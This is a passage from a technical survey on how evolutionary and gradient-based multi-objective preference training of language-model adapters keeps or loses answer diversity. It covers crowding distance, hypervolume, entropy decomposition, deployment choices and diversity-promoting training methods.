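Q would have a crowding distance of 1.50 without R, which would make it safer from deletion than S. But when both are present, Q and R split that distance, and one of them is deleted. Which one depends on how the program orders ties, and Ren, Qiu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Maintaining Diversity Provably Helps in Evolutionary Multimodal Optimization* that NSGA-II orders them at random. Half the time, the population loses its only adapter that recommends job training.

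EvoPref's archive would also keep only one of the two. If Q and R are equally honest, they belong in the same cell and neither dominates the other, so the archive keeps whichever the search found first. An unbounded Pareto archive is more likely to keep both, because it keeps exact ties, and when noise breaks a tie on three scores, usually neither adapter dominates the other. A rare view would still probably be lost. If 16 of 1,600 equally good adapters recommended job training, noise would leave about 32 of the 1,600 undominated, and on average only 0.3 of those would recommend job training.

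Equivalent solutions can also disappear by chance, without any crowding, through what biologists call genetic drift. In a population of 32 adapters where half recommend each policy and every offspring inherits the recommendation of a randomly chosen parent, the chance that two randomly drawn adapters disagree falls by 1/32 of its value each generation. After 50 generations, the length of an EvoPref run, that chance has dropped from 50% to about 10%, and in about 70% of runs one recommendation has disappeared completely. A mutation could bring it back, but would have no scoring advantage.

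How much variety a search loses depends on the problem. Peng and Ishibuchi ran NSGA-II on a problem with nine equivalent sets of optimal solutions. In a typical run, most of the solutions it found belonged to three of the sets, and almost none to the other six. NSGA-II kept more variety on the Two-on-One problem, where the optimal solutions form two mirror-image halves. Over 50 runs, the less common half made up 39% of the population on average. The halves meet in the middle, which probably makes it easier for offspring to cross from one to the other.

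### A good front from one kind of solution

Hypervolume, the usual measure of a front's quality, cannot detect this loss. It is the volume of the score combinations that a set dominates, measured from a reference point that is no better than any solution on any objective. Take two adapters with scores of (0.86, 0.76) and (0.72, 0.96), and a reference point of (0, 0). Their hypervolume is the area of two rectangles minus the overlap:

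0.86 × 0.76 + 0.72 × 0.96 − 0.72 × 0.76 ≈ 0.798

A third adapter with scores of (0.86, 0.76) would add nothing, whatever answers it gave. Preuss and colleagues say that a good hypervolume "tells only half the story".

In *Enhancing Decision Space Diversity in Evolutionary Multiobjective Algorithms*, Shir, Preuss and colleagues (2009) also measured solution diversity, defined as the average distance between two solutions in decision space divided by the diameter of that space. They ran five algorithms 30 times each on four artificial problems, with about 50 solutions per run. The table gives average results for four of the algorithms on Superspheres, a problem with several equivalent sets of optimal solutions.

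| Algorithm | Hypervolume | Solution diversity |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-MO | 3.205 | 0.115 |
| NSGA-II | 3.203 | 0.224 |
| Niching-CMA | 3.172 | 0.412 |
| NSGA-II with spacing in both spaces | 3.109 | 0.307 |

CMA-MO is a multi-objective version of CMA-ES. Niching-CMA is a related algorithm that divides its search into niches, which are groups of solutions kept a minimum distance apart. On this problem, the front is a quarter of a circle and the highest possible hypervolume is 4 − π/4, or about 3.215. CMA-MO reached 99.7% of that, but its solutions usually came from only one of the equivalent sets. Niching-CMA reached 98.7% and typically found three sets. CMA-MO therefore had the higher hypervolume but less than a third of Niching-CMA's solution diversity.

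Average distance is an imperfect measure of variety because it can reward clusters. *Comparative Analysis of Indicators for Multiobjective Diversity Optimization* (Pereverdieva, Ezendam and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. Four solutions spaced evenly from 0 to 1 have an average distance of 0.56. Placing two at each end raises the average to 0.67, even though this leaves only two different solutions. In the Superspheres experiment, the number of equivalent sets found supports the same conclusion as the average distance, so clustering is unlikely to explain the result.

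### Different scores, same answers

Conversely, adapters can have different scores but hardly differ in behaviour. Suppose 64 of the 256 prompts in a test batch invite a harmful answer and the other 192 are harmless. Two adapters have identical probability distributions over replies to the harmless prompts. The cautious one refuses 54 of the 64 risky prompts and the permissive one refuses 3. If the reward model gives every answer 0.8 and every refusal 0.3, and the safety classifier marks only the answers to risky prompts as unsafe, the scores are as follows.

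| Adapter | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Permissive | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Neither adapter dominates the other, and their scores are about as far apart as the extremes of EvoPref's reported front. The difference in scores comes entirely from 51 risky prompts, so a user who asks only for stories, recipes and jokes could switch between the adapters without noticing.

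A whole front can consist of adapters that differ only in how many risky prompts they refuse. Each extra refusal lowers helpfulness by 0.5/256 and raises harmlessness by 1/256, so adapters that refuse different numbers of risky prompts, from 3 to 54, all have different scores, and none dominates another. NSGA-II could fill its 32 places with these adapters, evenly spaced, and the population would have a large spread in scores and a good hypervolume.

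Selection on scores could also explain the concise and cautious styles that Guo and colleagues noticed among EvoPref's adapters, although no objective rewarded style. Caution affects the harmlessness score, and concise answers may score differently on helpfulness from long ones.

### Spacing solutions as well as scores

The same researchers developed remedies. The Omni-optimizer, a variant of NSGA-II that Tanabe and Ishibuchi describe, calculates one crowding distance from the scores and another from the solutions. If either distance is above average, the algorithm uses the larger one, so a solution can survive because its design is unusual even if its scores are not. Peng and Ishibuchi calculate crowding distance from scores alone, but compare each solution only with its nearest neighbours in decision space. Under that rule, adapters Q and R would not crowd each other if they were far enough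 apart in that space.

With this change, NSGA-II found all nine equivalent sets in the problem where it had mostly found three. On all ten test problems, it represented the optimal solutions better and the Pareto front slightly worse. Some loss is hard to avoid when the population has a fixed size. Tanabe and Ishibuchi illustrate this with two groups of 27 solutions to the same nine-set problem. The first group has 27 trade-offs, all from one equivalent set. The second has only three trade-offs but includes a version of each from all nine sets. With 32 adapters, a developer who wanted four political outlooks could have eight trade-offs for each. If the developer also wanted three writing styles for each outlook, there would be fewer than three trade-offs per combination.

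The loss can be small in practice. In *Enhancing Decision Space Diversity in Multi-Objective Evolutionary Optimization for the Diet Problem*, Nascimento, Meneghini and colleagues (2025) evolved diets with objectives such as cost and nutritional content. They added to the selection rule a measure of how much the diets differed, and got significantly more varied diets than NSGA-II produced, with comparable scores.

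Variety among equivalent solutions can even speed up a search. Ren, Qiu and colleagues changed how NSGA-II handles ties so that it favours the two most dissimilar solutions with the same score. Suppose the target is a string of 100 ones, and the population is stuck on strings with four zeros. A mutation that flips each bit with probability 1/100 would flip exactly those four zeros about once in 260 million attempts. If two strings have no zeros in the same place, crossover can combine their ones to reach the target with a probability of 1 in 256. This benefit may not carry over to adapters, since EvoPref's crossover works worst on parents that have little in common.

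Changing the spacing rule does not always make solutions more varied. In experiments by Shir and colleagues, NSGA-II with spacing in both spaces found more varied solutions than ordinary NSGA-II on Superspheres, but less varied ones on two of the other three problems. They argue that selection depends mainly on dominance early in a search, so a few good solutions can take over before spacing has much effect. Niching-CMA, which keeps its groups apart throughout the search, found the most varied solutions on all four problems.

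### Which differences count

Variety among adapters should be measured by comparing their answers, as Guo's thesis does with text embeddings, rather than in decision space, because very different weights can give identical answers. Evolving computer programs presents a similar difficulty, since differently written programs can do the same thing. *Semantics in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* (2021) measures the distance between programs by their outputs and reports fewer duplicates in the first layer.

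Someone must then decide which differences between answers matter. *A Unified Model for Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization* (2009) notes that a distance between solutions depends strongly on the problem. For open-ended text, there is no obvious choice. Suppose three adapters answer the question about income inequality. One recommends a higher minimum wage in two sentences, another recommends it in two pages, and the third recommends job training in two sentences. The first and third adapters are near-copies if the distance measures length, while the first and second are if it measures opinion. If only two adapters can be kept, the choice of measure therefore determines whether users get two different opinions or the same opinion at two lengths.

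The choice also depends on the task. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents' behaviour by their mix of actions, the locations they visit, their changes of direction and the area they cover. These measurements suit an agent that moves around, but they would not distinguish a pun from a satire.

With a general measure of distance, developers would not have to choose particular features, but the measure would also reward differences that nobody wants. An adapter that answers every question in rhyme is far from all the others, and so is one that confidently gives wrong dates. EvoPref's honesty test of 100 fixed questions might not catch the one that gives wrong dates. Developers would have to decide which unusual answers are valuable and which are faults, and that decision will be controversial for political or moral views.

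Tanabe and Ishibuchi describe an alternative that postpones the choice. The user first picks a solution from an ordinary Pareto front, and a second search then looks for solutions that have nearly the same scores but are as different from it as possible. They suggest this may work better than maintaining variety throughout the search when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, as it does for adapters, though they say nobody has tested this thoroughly. The second search would still need a measure of difference, but the user could choose it after reading the first adapter's answers. A novelist who liked an adapter's balance of caution and helpfulness but found its plots predictable could ask for different plots.

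## Diversity between models and diversity within a model

A member of an evolutionary population is usually a single fixed design, such as a bicycle frame, a launch plan or a string of bits, so the population has variety only if its members differ. A language model is a distribution over answers, so even one model can give varied answers, and mode collapse is the loss of that variety within a model. Crowding distance and archives keep the members of a population apart, but they do not stop each model from collapsing to one answer.

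### Splitting the variety of answers in two

Entropy measures variety in bits. If answer y has probability p(y), the entropy is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) × log₂ p(y)

The entropy is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer, 1 bit for two equally likely answers and 3 bits for eight, because each extra bit doubles the number. Here Y should be the kind of answer, such as which joke a model tells, because otherwise every rewording would count as a new answer.

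Now suppose a program picks a model M at random from a set, sends it a fixed prompt and records the answer Y. The total variety splits exactly into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | M) + I(Y; M)

H(Y | M) is the average entropy of the individual models, weighted by how often the program picks each one. The mutual information, I(Y; M), is the entropy that the choice of model adds. It is zero if all the models have the same distribution and never more than log₂ of the number of models. For 32 adapters the limit is 5 bits, and for the 187 in an average EvoPref archive it is about 7.5 bits. A set reaches the limit only if the program picks every model equally often and no two models ever give the same answer.

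Two models that each repeat a different joke have a total of 1 bit of entropy, all of it from the choice of model. One model with eight equally likely jokes has 3 bits. It would take eight single-joke models to match that, and a thousand single-opening models to match one model with a thousand equally likely story openings.

Real sets of models can fall far short of the limit. Choosing among the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested could in theory have added 3.9 bits. But in their single-metaphor replies about time, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, or about 0.9 bits, and that total includes variety both within and between models. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so other prompts would probably leave more room for models to differ. But their models came from three companies, whereas EvoPref's adapters share one base model and probably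 have more in common.

To measure diversity between models and diversity within a model separately, a tester has to sample each model repeatedly. If the tester takes one answer from each of 187 adapters, the sample can't reveal variety within any adapter, so all the variety seems to come from differences between adapters, even if the 187 are identical copies. The 100 answers that Guo and colleagues read to explain EvoPref's variety have this problem if they came from the whole archive, because most of the adapters in the sample then supplied only one answer each.

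### What reaches the user

In the income-inequality survey that Slocum and colleagues imagine, the minimum wage has a 55% share, job training 20%, a basic income 15% and lower taxes 10%. Twenty adapters could reproduce these shares if eleven always recommended the minimum wage, four job training, three a basic income and two lower taxes. A single model could also reproduce them by recommending each policy with a probability equal to its share. Both systems' recommendations have an entropy of 1.68 bits, but users of the twenty adapters would see that variety only under some forms of deployment.

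| Deployment | Variety for one person who asks repeatedly (bits) | Variety across all users (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One adapter for everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter chosen by prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter chosen by user profile | 0 | 1.68 if users divide as in the survey |
| Random adapter for each conversation | 0 within a conversation, 1.68 across conversations | 1.68 |
| One varied model | 1.68 | 1.68 |

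Guo and colleagues use the first method when they pick the safest adapter with acceptable helpfulness. A developer could instead measure how varied each adapter's answers are and pick the most varied adapter, if the archive happens to contain one with varied answers.

Guo and colleagues also suggest choosing an adapter to suit the context, with cautious adapters for sensitive questions and more direct ones for harmless requests. This could improve the answers, because no single adapter would have to handle both kinds of prompt well. But a fixed rule picks the same adapter every time it receives the same prompt, so a request for a coffee joke always goes to the same distribution. Switching adds a delay of about 8%, according to Guo's thesis, and the 28 adapters together add only 2.6% to the size of the base model.

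Choosing an adapter for each user makes sense when users have stable needs that differ. A hospital, for example, wants the same caution in every reply. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) recommends preparing a set of solutions when developers do not know users' preferences in advance or expect them to change. One of its examples is a reservoir, where a local council can compare trade-offs between storing water for farmers and protecting people on the shore from floods before it picks one. An archive of adapters could allow the same comparison between caution and helpfulness.

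The same method works badly for someone who wants to hear a range of views. If a profile suggests that a person supports raising the minimum wage, the system recommends raising it every time, even though the answers across all users look balanced. One model that can vary its recommendation between replies, or list several in a single reply, would serve that person better.

If each conversation uses a random adapter, one person can notice the differences between models. With the twenty adapters, five separate conversations have a 5% chance of all producing the same recommendation, while five requests within one conversation always do. The disadvantage is that the same person might get a cautious adapter on Monday and a permissive one on Tuesday. Drawing a new adapter for each reply would bring the variety into a single conversation, but the tone and caution could then change from one reply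 to the next.

Developers can also merge the adapters' weights into one model. This removes the variety that came from choosing between models, and the merged model might not keep the original adapters' answers. Suppose one adapter, asked to name a cheese, answers cheddar 94.99% of the time, brie 5% and gouda 0.01%, and another has the same figures with cheddar and gouda swapped. Choosing between them at random gives cheddar and gouda 47.5% of the time each. Averaging their weights may instead come close to averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, which favours answers that neither adapter gives a very low probability. The merged model would then answer brie 72% of the time and cheddar and gouda 14% each.

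### Random choice and dents in the front

Guo and colleagues argue that EvoPref can find trade-offs that rewarded soups misses, because averaging models' weights reaches only convex parts of the Pareto front. In a non-convex part, the front falls below a straight line between two of its other points.

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example with three actions, whose rewards on two objectives are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). No action dominates another, but no weighted average favours the third. With weights that add up to one, the third action always scores 1, and the better of the other two scores at least 1.5. Ranking by dominance therefore has an advantage when searching for single designs. If the actions were three bicycle frames, a search that used weighted averages would miss the third, while NSGA-II could keep it because it ranks by dominance.

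A system that can choose at random does not need the third action. If it takes each of the first two half the time, it earns (1.5, 1.5) on average, which dominates (1, 1). The same is true of language models, because a model's average score is linear in its answer probabilities. On objective i, model π scores the average over prompts x of

Σ_y π(y | x) × rᵢ(x, y)

where rᵢ(x, y) is the score of a single answer. A system that uses one model with probability q and another the rest of the time therefore scores q times the first model's average plus 1 − q times the second's. The two adapters near the extremes of EvoPref's front score about (0.86, 0.76) and (0.72, 0.96) for helpfulness and harmlessness. A coin flip between them averages (0.79, 0.86). An adapter that evolution found in a dent, at (0.77, 0.84) for example, would be worse on both scores.

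In general, if no weighted average favours a solution, some random mixture of other solutions does at least as well on every score. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) describes the average scores that random policies can achieve as a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that weighted averages find every Pareto-optimal policy when the scores form such a shape. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a single adapter that takes the user's preferred weights as input, and proved that this recovers the whole front if the model can represent every distribution over answers. A rank-16 adapter probably cannot, but choosing between two adapters at random does not require either one to represent the mixture.

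Rewarded soups differs from choosing between models at random because it mixes their weights instead of their answers. Scores are not linear in a model's weights, so a merged model can score above or below the line between its parents' scores. Evolution may therefore beat rewarded soups at some trade-offs, but only a direct comparison would show whether it does. To beat random choice as well, evolution would have to find adapters that score above the line, and a search that maximises weighted averages of the scores could also find the best of those.

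The same linearity means that a complete Pareto front does not require any varied models. For any fixed weighting of the objectives, some best model gives a single answer to each prompt, because putting probability on worse answers lowers the weighted score and spreading it over equally good ones does not raise it. Choosing at random between such models gives the rest of the front. EvoPref's three scores include no penalty for departing from the base model, so a perfect search could return a front made entirely of collapsed models. A run of 1,600 tests will fall far short of a perfect search, but the scores still do not reward variety within an adapter.

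### Moderate only on average

Choosing at random between a reckless model and one that refuses produces moderate behaviour only on average. Suppose a risky question has three possible replies, each scored for helpfulness and safety. A reckless answer scores (1, 0), a refusal (0, 1) and a careful partial answer (0.40, 0.55). A system that gives the reckless answer 40% of the time and refuses otherwise averages (0.40, 0.60), which dominates the careful answer. But if a reply's value is the product of its two scores, the careful answer has a value of 0.22 and the other two have a value of zero.

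Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of individual outcomes. Only the average matters to a commuter whose flexible employer lets them make up for a late day with an early one, but each journey matters if the employer fines every late arrival. They would rule out a random policy for operating dam gates if it had any chance of draining the reservoir onto a town, however good its average outcome. Random policies are easier to defend when the objectives are the interests of different groups. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that they can then achieve fairer average outcomes than deterministic policies.

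For risky questions, people want each reply to be acceptable. But this does not support the claim about non-convex fronts, because EvoPref also ranks its adapters by averages. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the problem with averages "safety compensation". In their example, two answers have safety costs of −10 and 5, where anything above zero is unsafe. The average of −2.5 meets the safety requirement even though the second answer is unsafe. They also trained a model whose average cost was acceptable although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost did not make the model safer, but training with a penalty on each unsafe answer did.

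An adapter with middling scores in EvoPref's archive might therefore give careful answers, or it might answer some prompts recklessly and refuse others. Developers cannot tell which from the archive. They could score each reply for the combination they want before averaging, for instance by multiplying its helpfulness by its safety, as Yuan and colleagues did. Careful answers would then score higher than a mix of reckless answers and refusals. But the new score is still an average over replies, so choosing randomly between adapters would also fill any dents in a front built from such scores.

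### Answers as the population

Evolution has a closer parallel inside a single model. The possible answers to a prompt form a population, each answer's probability is its share of that population, and training acts as selection. In evolutionary game theory, which studies how competing strategies spread, the basic model of selection is the replicator equation:

rate of change of p(y) = p(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

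Under the replicator equation, answers with above-average rewards gain probability and those with below-average rewards lose it. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) connects this equation to natural policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that measures the size of a training step by how much it changes the model's probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives the equation exactly for a model that chooses from a fixed list of options.

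If the rewards stay fixed, then after training time t the probability of each answer is proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(t × r(y))

where p₀ is the starting distribution. This is the optimum of KL-penalised training with t in place of 1/β, so longer selection has the same effect as a weaker penalty. Suppose a joke with reward 1.0 starts at 1% and a joke with reward 0.9 starts at 99%. The better joke catches up at t = 46 and reaches 99% at t = 92. With nothing to restrain selection, the best answer takes over, however small its advantage.

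Under the replicator equation, the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with equal rewards never changes. Ordinary policy gradient does not preserve this ratio because, as Hennes and colleagues show, its updates contain an extra factor, the answer's own probability. This factor produces the rich-get-richer effect that Sinha and colleagues analysed. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) therefore treats the replicator equation as an idealisation of real training. Real training also works from samples. If it draws 16 answers to a prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of not appearing among them, in which case it gets no direct credit for its quality. Rare answers can thus disappear by chance, much as rare recommendations can disappear from a small population of adapters.

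Evolutionary theory also suggests ways to restrain selection, such as mutation, which keeps reintroducing rare types. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) pairs the selection-mutation equation with training that includes an entropy bonus, a reward for spreading probability over more answers. The KL penalty has a similar effect because it returns probability to answers that have become much rarer than in the reference model.

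Another approach is to make success depend on rarity, so that similar individuals compete mainly with each other. NSGA-II's crowding distance does this for adapters with similar scores, but it does not change the probability of any answer within an adapter. To counter mode collapse, a crowding rule would have to act on the answers themselves. Suppose a model produces 16 coffee jokes, of which 15 are the same pun, with a reward of 0.8, and one is a different joke, with a reward of 0.7. Selection on quality alone makes the pun even more common. If the 15 copies share a single reward of 0.8, each gets about 0.05, and the other joke gains probability until it reaches 47% and the pun falls to 53%. Sinha and colleagues' remedy works this way, dividing each answer's reward by its frequency.

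## Other ways to keep a preference-trained model diverse

In tests, several training methods have increased the diversity of a single model's answers. A Pareto archive doesn't do this, because it stores models without changing their answers. Other methods make a set of models differ from one another, or spread their scores along a Pareto front. Some of these use gradients instead of evolution, so they help show whether a spread in scores requires an evolutionary algorithm.

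### A separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers. H(π, π_ref), the cross-entropy, is high when the model often gives answers that are rare in the reference model. Because β multiplies both, a developer who loosens the tie to the reference model also weakens the incentive for variety. Slocum and colleagues gave entropy its own weight, α, and trained models to maximise

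E[r(x, y)] + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The optimal odds between two answers are then

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / α)

When β is 0.1, the reference model is neutral and 60% of raters prefer A, ordinary training corresponds to α = 0.1 and produces a model that gives A 98% of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 88%, and at α = 1 the model matches the raters' 60%. But a high α also flattens the reference model's distribution, which makes rare answers more common, including some that are rare because they are bad. At α = 1, if two answers have equal reward and the reference model gives one a thousandth as often as the other, the trained model gives it half as often.

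The usual way to get more varied answers is to raise the sampling temperature, but this flattens the probabilities separately for each token, so errors accumulate over a long answer. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.1% to 1%, the chance that a 200-token answer has no such token falls from 82% to 13%. The separate entropy weight acts more like a temperature for whole answers, and at the optimum it keeps them in the same order of probability as they have under DPO.

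Slocum and colleagues trained adapters on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with the HH-RLHF dataset. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts and compared each of three measures of diversity with each of three measures of quality. In all nine pairings, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO at higher temperatures, and in six it also beat the other sampling methods they tried. This is direct evidence that the method increases diversity within a model, though quality fell at high values of α. Guo and colleagues used the same base model and source of prompts for EvoPref, so the two methods are an obvious pair to compare, but nobody has yet done so.

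Variety also helped on hard school-level mathematics problems. With 128 attempts per problem, the method beat DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best because its most common approach usually worked.

### Rewards for rare answers

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy of Sinha and colleagues, shares a reward among identical answers, much as fitness sharing does among similar individuals in an evolutionary algorithm. Training samples a group of answers and replaces each reward r with

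r / max(p̂, ε)

where p̂ is the share of the group that gave the same answer. The minimum ε stops very rare answers from earning enormous rewards.

Sinha and colleagues tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of reasoning puzzles that each have many valid solutions, such as different causal graphs that fit the same data. They sampled each trained model repeatedly and measured the share of valid solutions that appeared.

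| Puzzle | GRPO (%) | Inverse probability scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Boolean programs | 9.5 | 60.7 |

The gain in diversity within a model is large but depends on the settings. On the causal graphs, the share of solutions found ranged from 17.6% to 43.9% across 15 combinations of group size and ε. The table shows the best of these results.

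At the idealised optimum, an answer's probability is proportional to its reward. This works well when wrong answers get no reward, but reward models usually give mediocre answers some. Suppose ten excellent jokes have a reward of 1 each and 1,000 dull ones have a reward of 0.05. The dull jokes have 50 of the 60 points of total reward, so the model would tell a dull joke 83% of the time. Sinha and colleagues warn that more diversity can preserve low-quality answers.

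The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same, which is easy for graphs but hard for stories. It preserves only the differences that the rule can detect. In a small grid test, the trained model reached both of two equally good destinations but used only a few of the possible routes to each.

### Rewards for distance between answers

Measuring distance between texts avoids the need to count identical answers. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), gives the model each training prompt six times, with a different numbered role in the instructions each time. The roles have no descriptions, so the model has to work out how they should differ. Apart from some penalties, the reward for an answer is

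quality reward + 100 × gate × distance to the nearest other answer

The gate is 1 if a separate reward model scores the answer above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The threshold depends on the scores of five answers the starting model gave to the same prompt. The penalties discourage answers that are too long, switch language or mention the role.

In the main test, which used the openly available model Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers to open-ended prompts from 0.132 to 0.482. DivPO, a version of DPO that favours rare, good answers over common, poor ones, reached 0.274. MoDA also raised average accuracy on seven standard tests from 62.9% to 73.2%, though two of the tests account for more than four-fifths of that gain. Accuracy was measured without roles, so it does not reflect the quality of the varied answers. When the model had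 to propose future scientific papers, the embedding distance rose only from 0.155 to 0.176, and quality fell slightly.

A reward for distance can make a single distribution more varied without a population of models or roles. In a comparison of shorter training runs, training with six roles raised the distance to 0.257, while training with one role raised it to 0.239, or 86% of the gain. This suggests that the variety does not come mainly from each role acting like a separate model and repeating its own favourite answer.

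With reasoning on, the embedding distance between MoDA's answers to the same prompt reached 0.909. That is suspiciously high, because answers to unrelated prompts were about that far apart in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, and answers to one prompt should have more in common. Their embedding model may differ from MoDA's, though. MoDA's quality score on NoveltyBench, a test of varied but useful answers, also fell from 4.90 to 3.39 with reasoning on.

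### Choosing a subject before writing

Fine-tuning on examples can narrow a model before preference training begins. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, addressed this earlier stage by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it. If z stands for a list of tags such as topic, location and characters, the trained model should follow

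P(y | x) = Σ_z R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

Springer and colleagues put tags before each passage in the pretraining data, so the model learned a broad distribution of tags, R. The fine-tuning examples also had tags, but training did not reward the model for predicting them. The model therefore learned how to write good answers for given tags, Q, without learning to prefer the tags common in the examples. In use, it generates tags and then an answer that fits them.

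They measured how varied the stories from three sizes of model were by averaging the entropy of features such as genre, location and the main character's name.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with tags | Loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

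The stories in each test came from one model, so the method preserved diversity within a model. It hardly affected accuracy on standard tests, where the largest model scored 62.3% with tags and 62.4% without them.

Springer and colleagues did not test preference training. A later stage that rewards complete answers could still teach the model to choose the few tags that score best, unless that stage also leaves the tags out of its updates. The method is also hard to add to an existing model. The one-billion-weight model's diversity score was 7.67 with tags in its pretraining data and 7.06 without them.

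### Sets of models chosen to differ

CycleQD, a method from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, evolves language models with a variant of MAP-Elites. It creates new models by merging existing ones and mutating the result. It treats the score on one task, such as coding, as the quality to improve and the scores on the other tasks as behaviour descriptors, and it rotates which task provides the quality score. Because the descriptors are task scores, CycleQD keeps models with different mixtures of skills, but two models with the same skills and different taste in jokes would compete for the same cell of the archive.

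A direct measure of difference between models appears in the work of Dhar, Das and Deb (2026), in *Multi-Objective Orchestration of Small Language Model Ensembles*. They fine-tuned five models with between 82 million and 7 billion weights to reply to people seeking mental-health support, and then searched for the best share w of each model in an ensemble. Their diversity objective is

Σ_{i<j} w_i × w_j × JS(M_i, M_j)

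JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two models have the same distribution over answers and highest when they have no answers in common. The other objectives were accuracy and low toxicity. NSGA-III found 35 sets of shares that did not dominate one another. The most diverse set gave four of the models between 23% and 25% each.

This search probably did not need an evolutionary algorithm. NSGA-III set only the weights of the three objectives, and an ordinary optimiser then calculated the shares. With 92 candidates and 100 generations, NSGA-III could try about 9,200 weightings, while a grid covering every weighting in steps of 1% has only 5,151.

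The ensemble also discards much of the variety it contains. Each model writes five candidate replies, and a program returns the one whose embedding is closest to a weighted average of the models' most likely replies. This tends to exclude unusual replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the most diverse ensemble 5.87 out of 10 for diversity, compared with 5.05 for a single model with 70 billion weights. On questions about careers, the scores were almost equal, at 6.7 and 6.6. Dhar and colleagues do not report how much the ensemble's final replies vary when the same question is repeated. The ensemble's clearest gains were in memory, where it needed 9.2 gigabytes instead of 40, and in accuracy.

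### Trade-offs without evolution

Gradient methods have produced sets of language models with different trade-offs since at least 2023, when Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups, which averages the weights of models trained on different rewards. In 2024, Mukherjee and colleagues proposed HaM, which trains a set of models to maximise their joint hypervolume, as SMS-EMOA does by evolution. This encourages diversity only in the models' scores.

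Hierarchical experts (HoE), a method for multi-objective alignment, refines averaging. Li and colleagues started with existing models that each specialised in one reward and compressed what each had learned into an adapter. They merged these adapters in different proportions to make others for intermediate trade-offs, then trained small routers that set how strongly each adapter acts on a given input. When a user states how much each objective matters, the system combines the experts closest to that preference.

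On HelpSteer, a dataset that rates answers for five qualities, HoE had the highest average score when all five counted equally, at 62.1 compared with 58.2 for rewarded soups. But it offered a narrower range of trade-offs than RiC, which puts the user's preferences into the prompt. When the preferred weights on complexity and verbosity each rose from 0.20 to 0.33, HoE's verbosity score rose from 47.5 to 49.3 and its helpfulness score fell from 70.4 to 69.8. With the same change in weights, RiC's verbosity score rose from 43.8 to 49.9 and its helpfulness score fell from 71.5 to 67.7.

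The conference version by Li and colleagues extends the tests to 16 objectives and 200 preferences. HoE and rewarded soups show that developers can get a spread in scores without an evolutionary algorithm. Nobody has run EvoPref and HoE on the same test, so it is unclear which approach gives the better front. The comparisons between HoE and its rivals use reward scores and win rates, which do not measure whether the resulting models repeat themselves.

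PAMA, by contrast, ends each run with one model rather than a spread, although its name stands for Pareto multi-objective alignment. He and Maghsudi (2025) proved in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* that the algorithm converges to a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the model would improve every objective. Throughout training, it replaces negative advantages with zero, then adjusts the objectives' weights to make the combined training signal as small as possible. If an answer's advantage is 0.6 for humour and 0.2 for length, the combined signal is 0.2. If the answer is funnier but shorter than average, the signal is zero.

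PAMA's update therefore favours answers that do well on every reward and gives specialised ones little or no credit. He and Maghsudi tested it on models with up to seven billion weights, using two rewards at a time and a single GPU. In their training curves, PAMA usually balanced the rewards better than two other gradient methods. The study did not measure how varied the answers were.

### Adding variety to a Pareto archive

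An archive can hold models trained with any of these methods. A developer could train adapters with several values of Slocum and colleagues' α and compare them in the archive on average reward and measured variety. The developer could also add adapters trained with inverse probability scaling or MoDA's reward, and merged adapters like those in HoE could provide more trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. The tag method needs a base model pretrained with tags, but every adapter on that base could then use them.

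Evolution could also search for variety directly. It needs only a score for each adapter, so the score can measure a property of a whole set of answers, such as the number of different jokes in 16 attempts. Methods that train on single answers first have to turn that property into a reward for each answer. EvoPref could measure variety without generating more answers. It already generates 256 to test an adapter, one for each of 256 prompts. It could instead generate 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, although the quality scores would then depend on fewer prompts.

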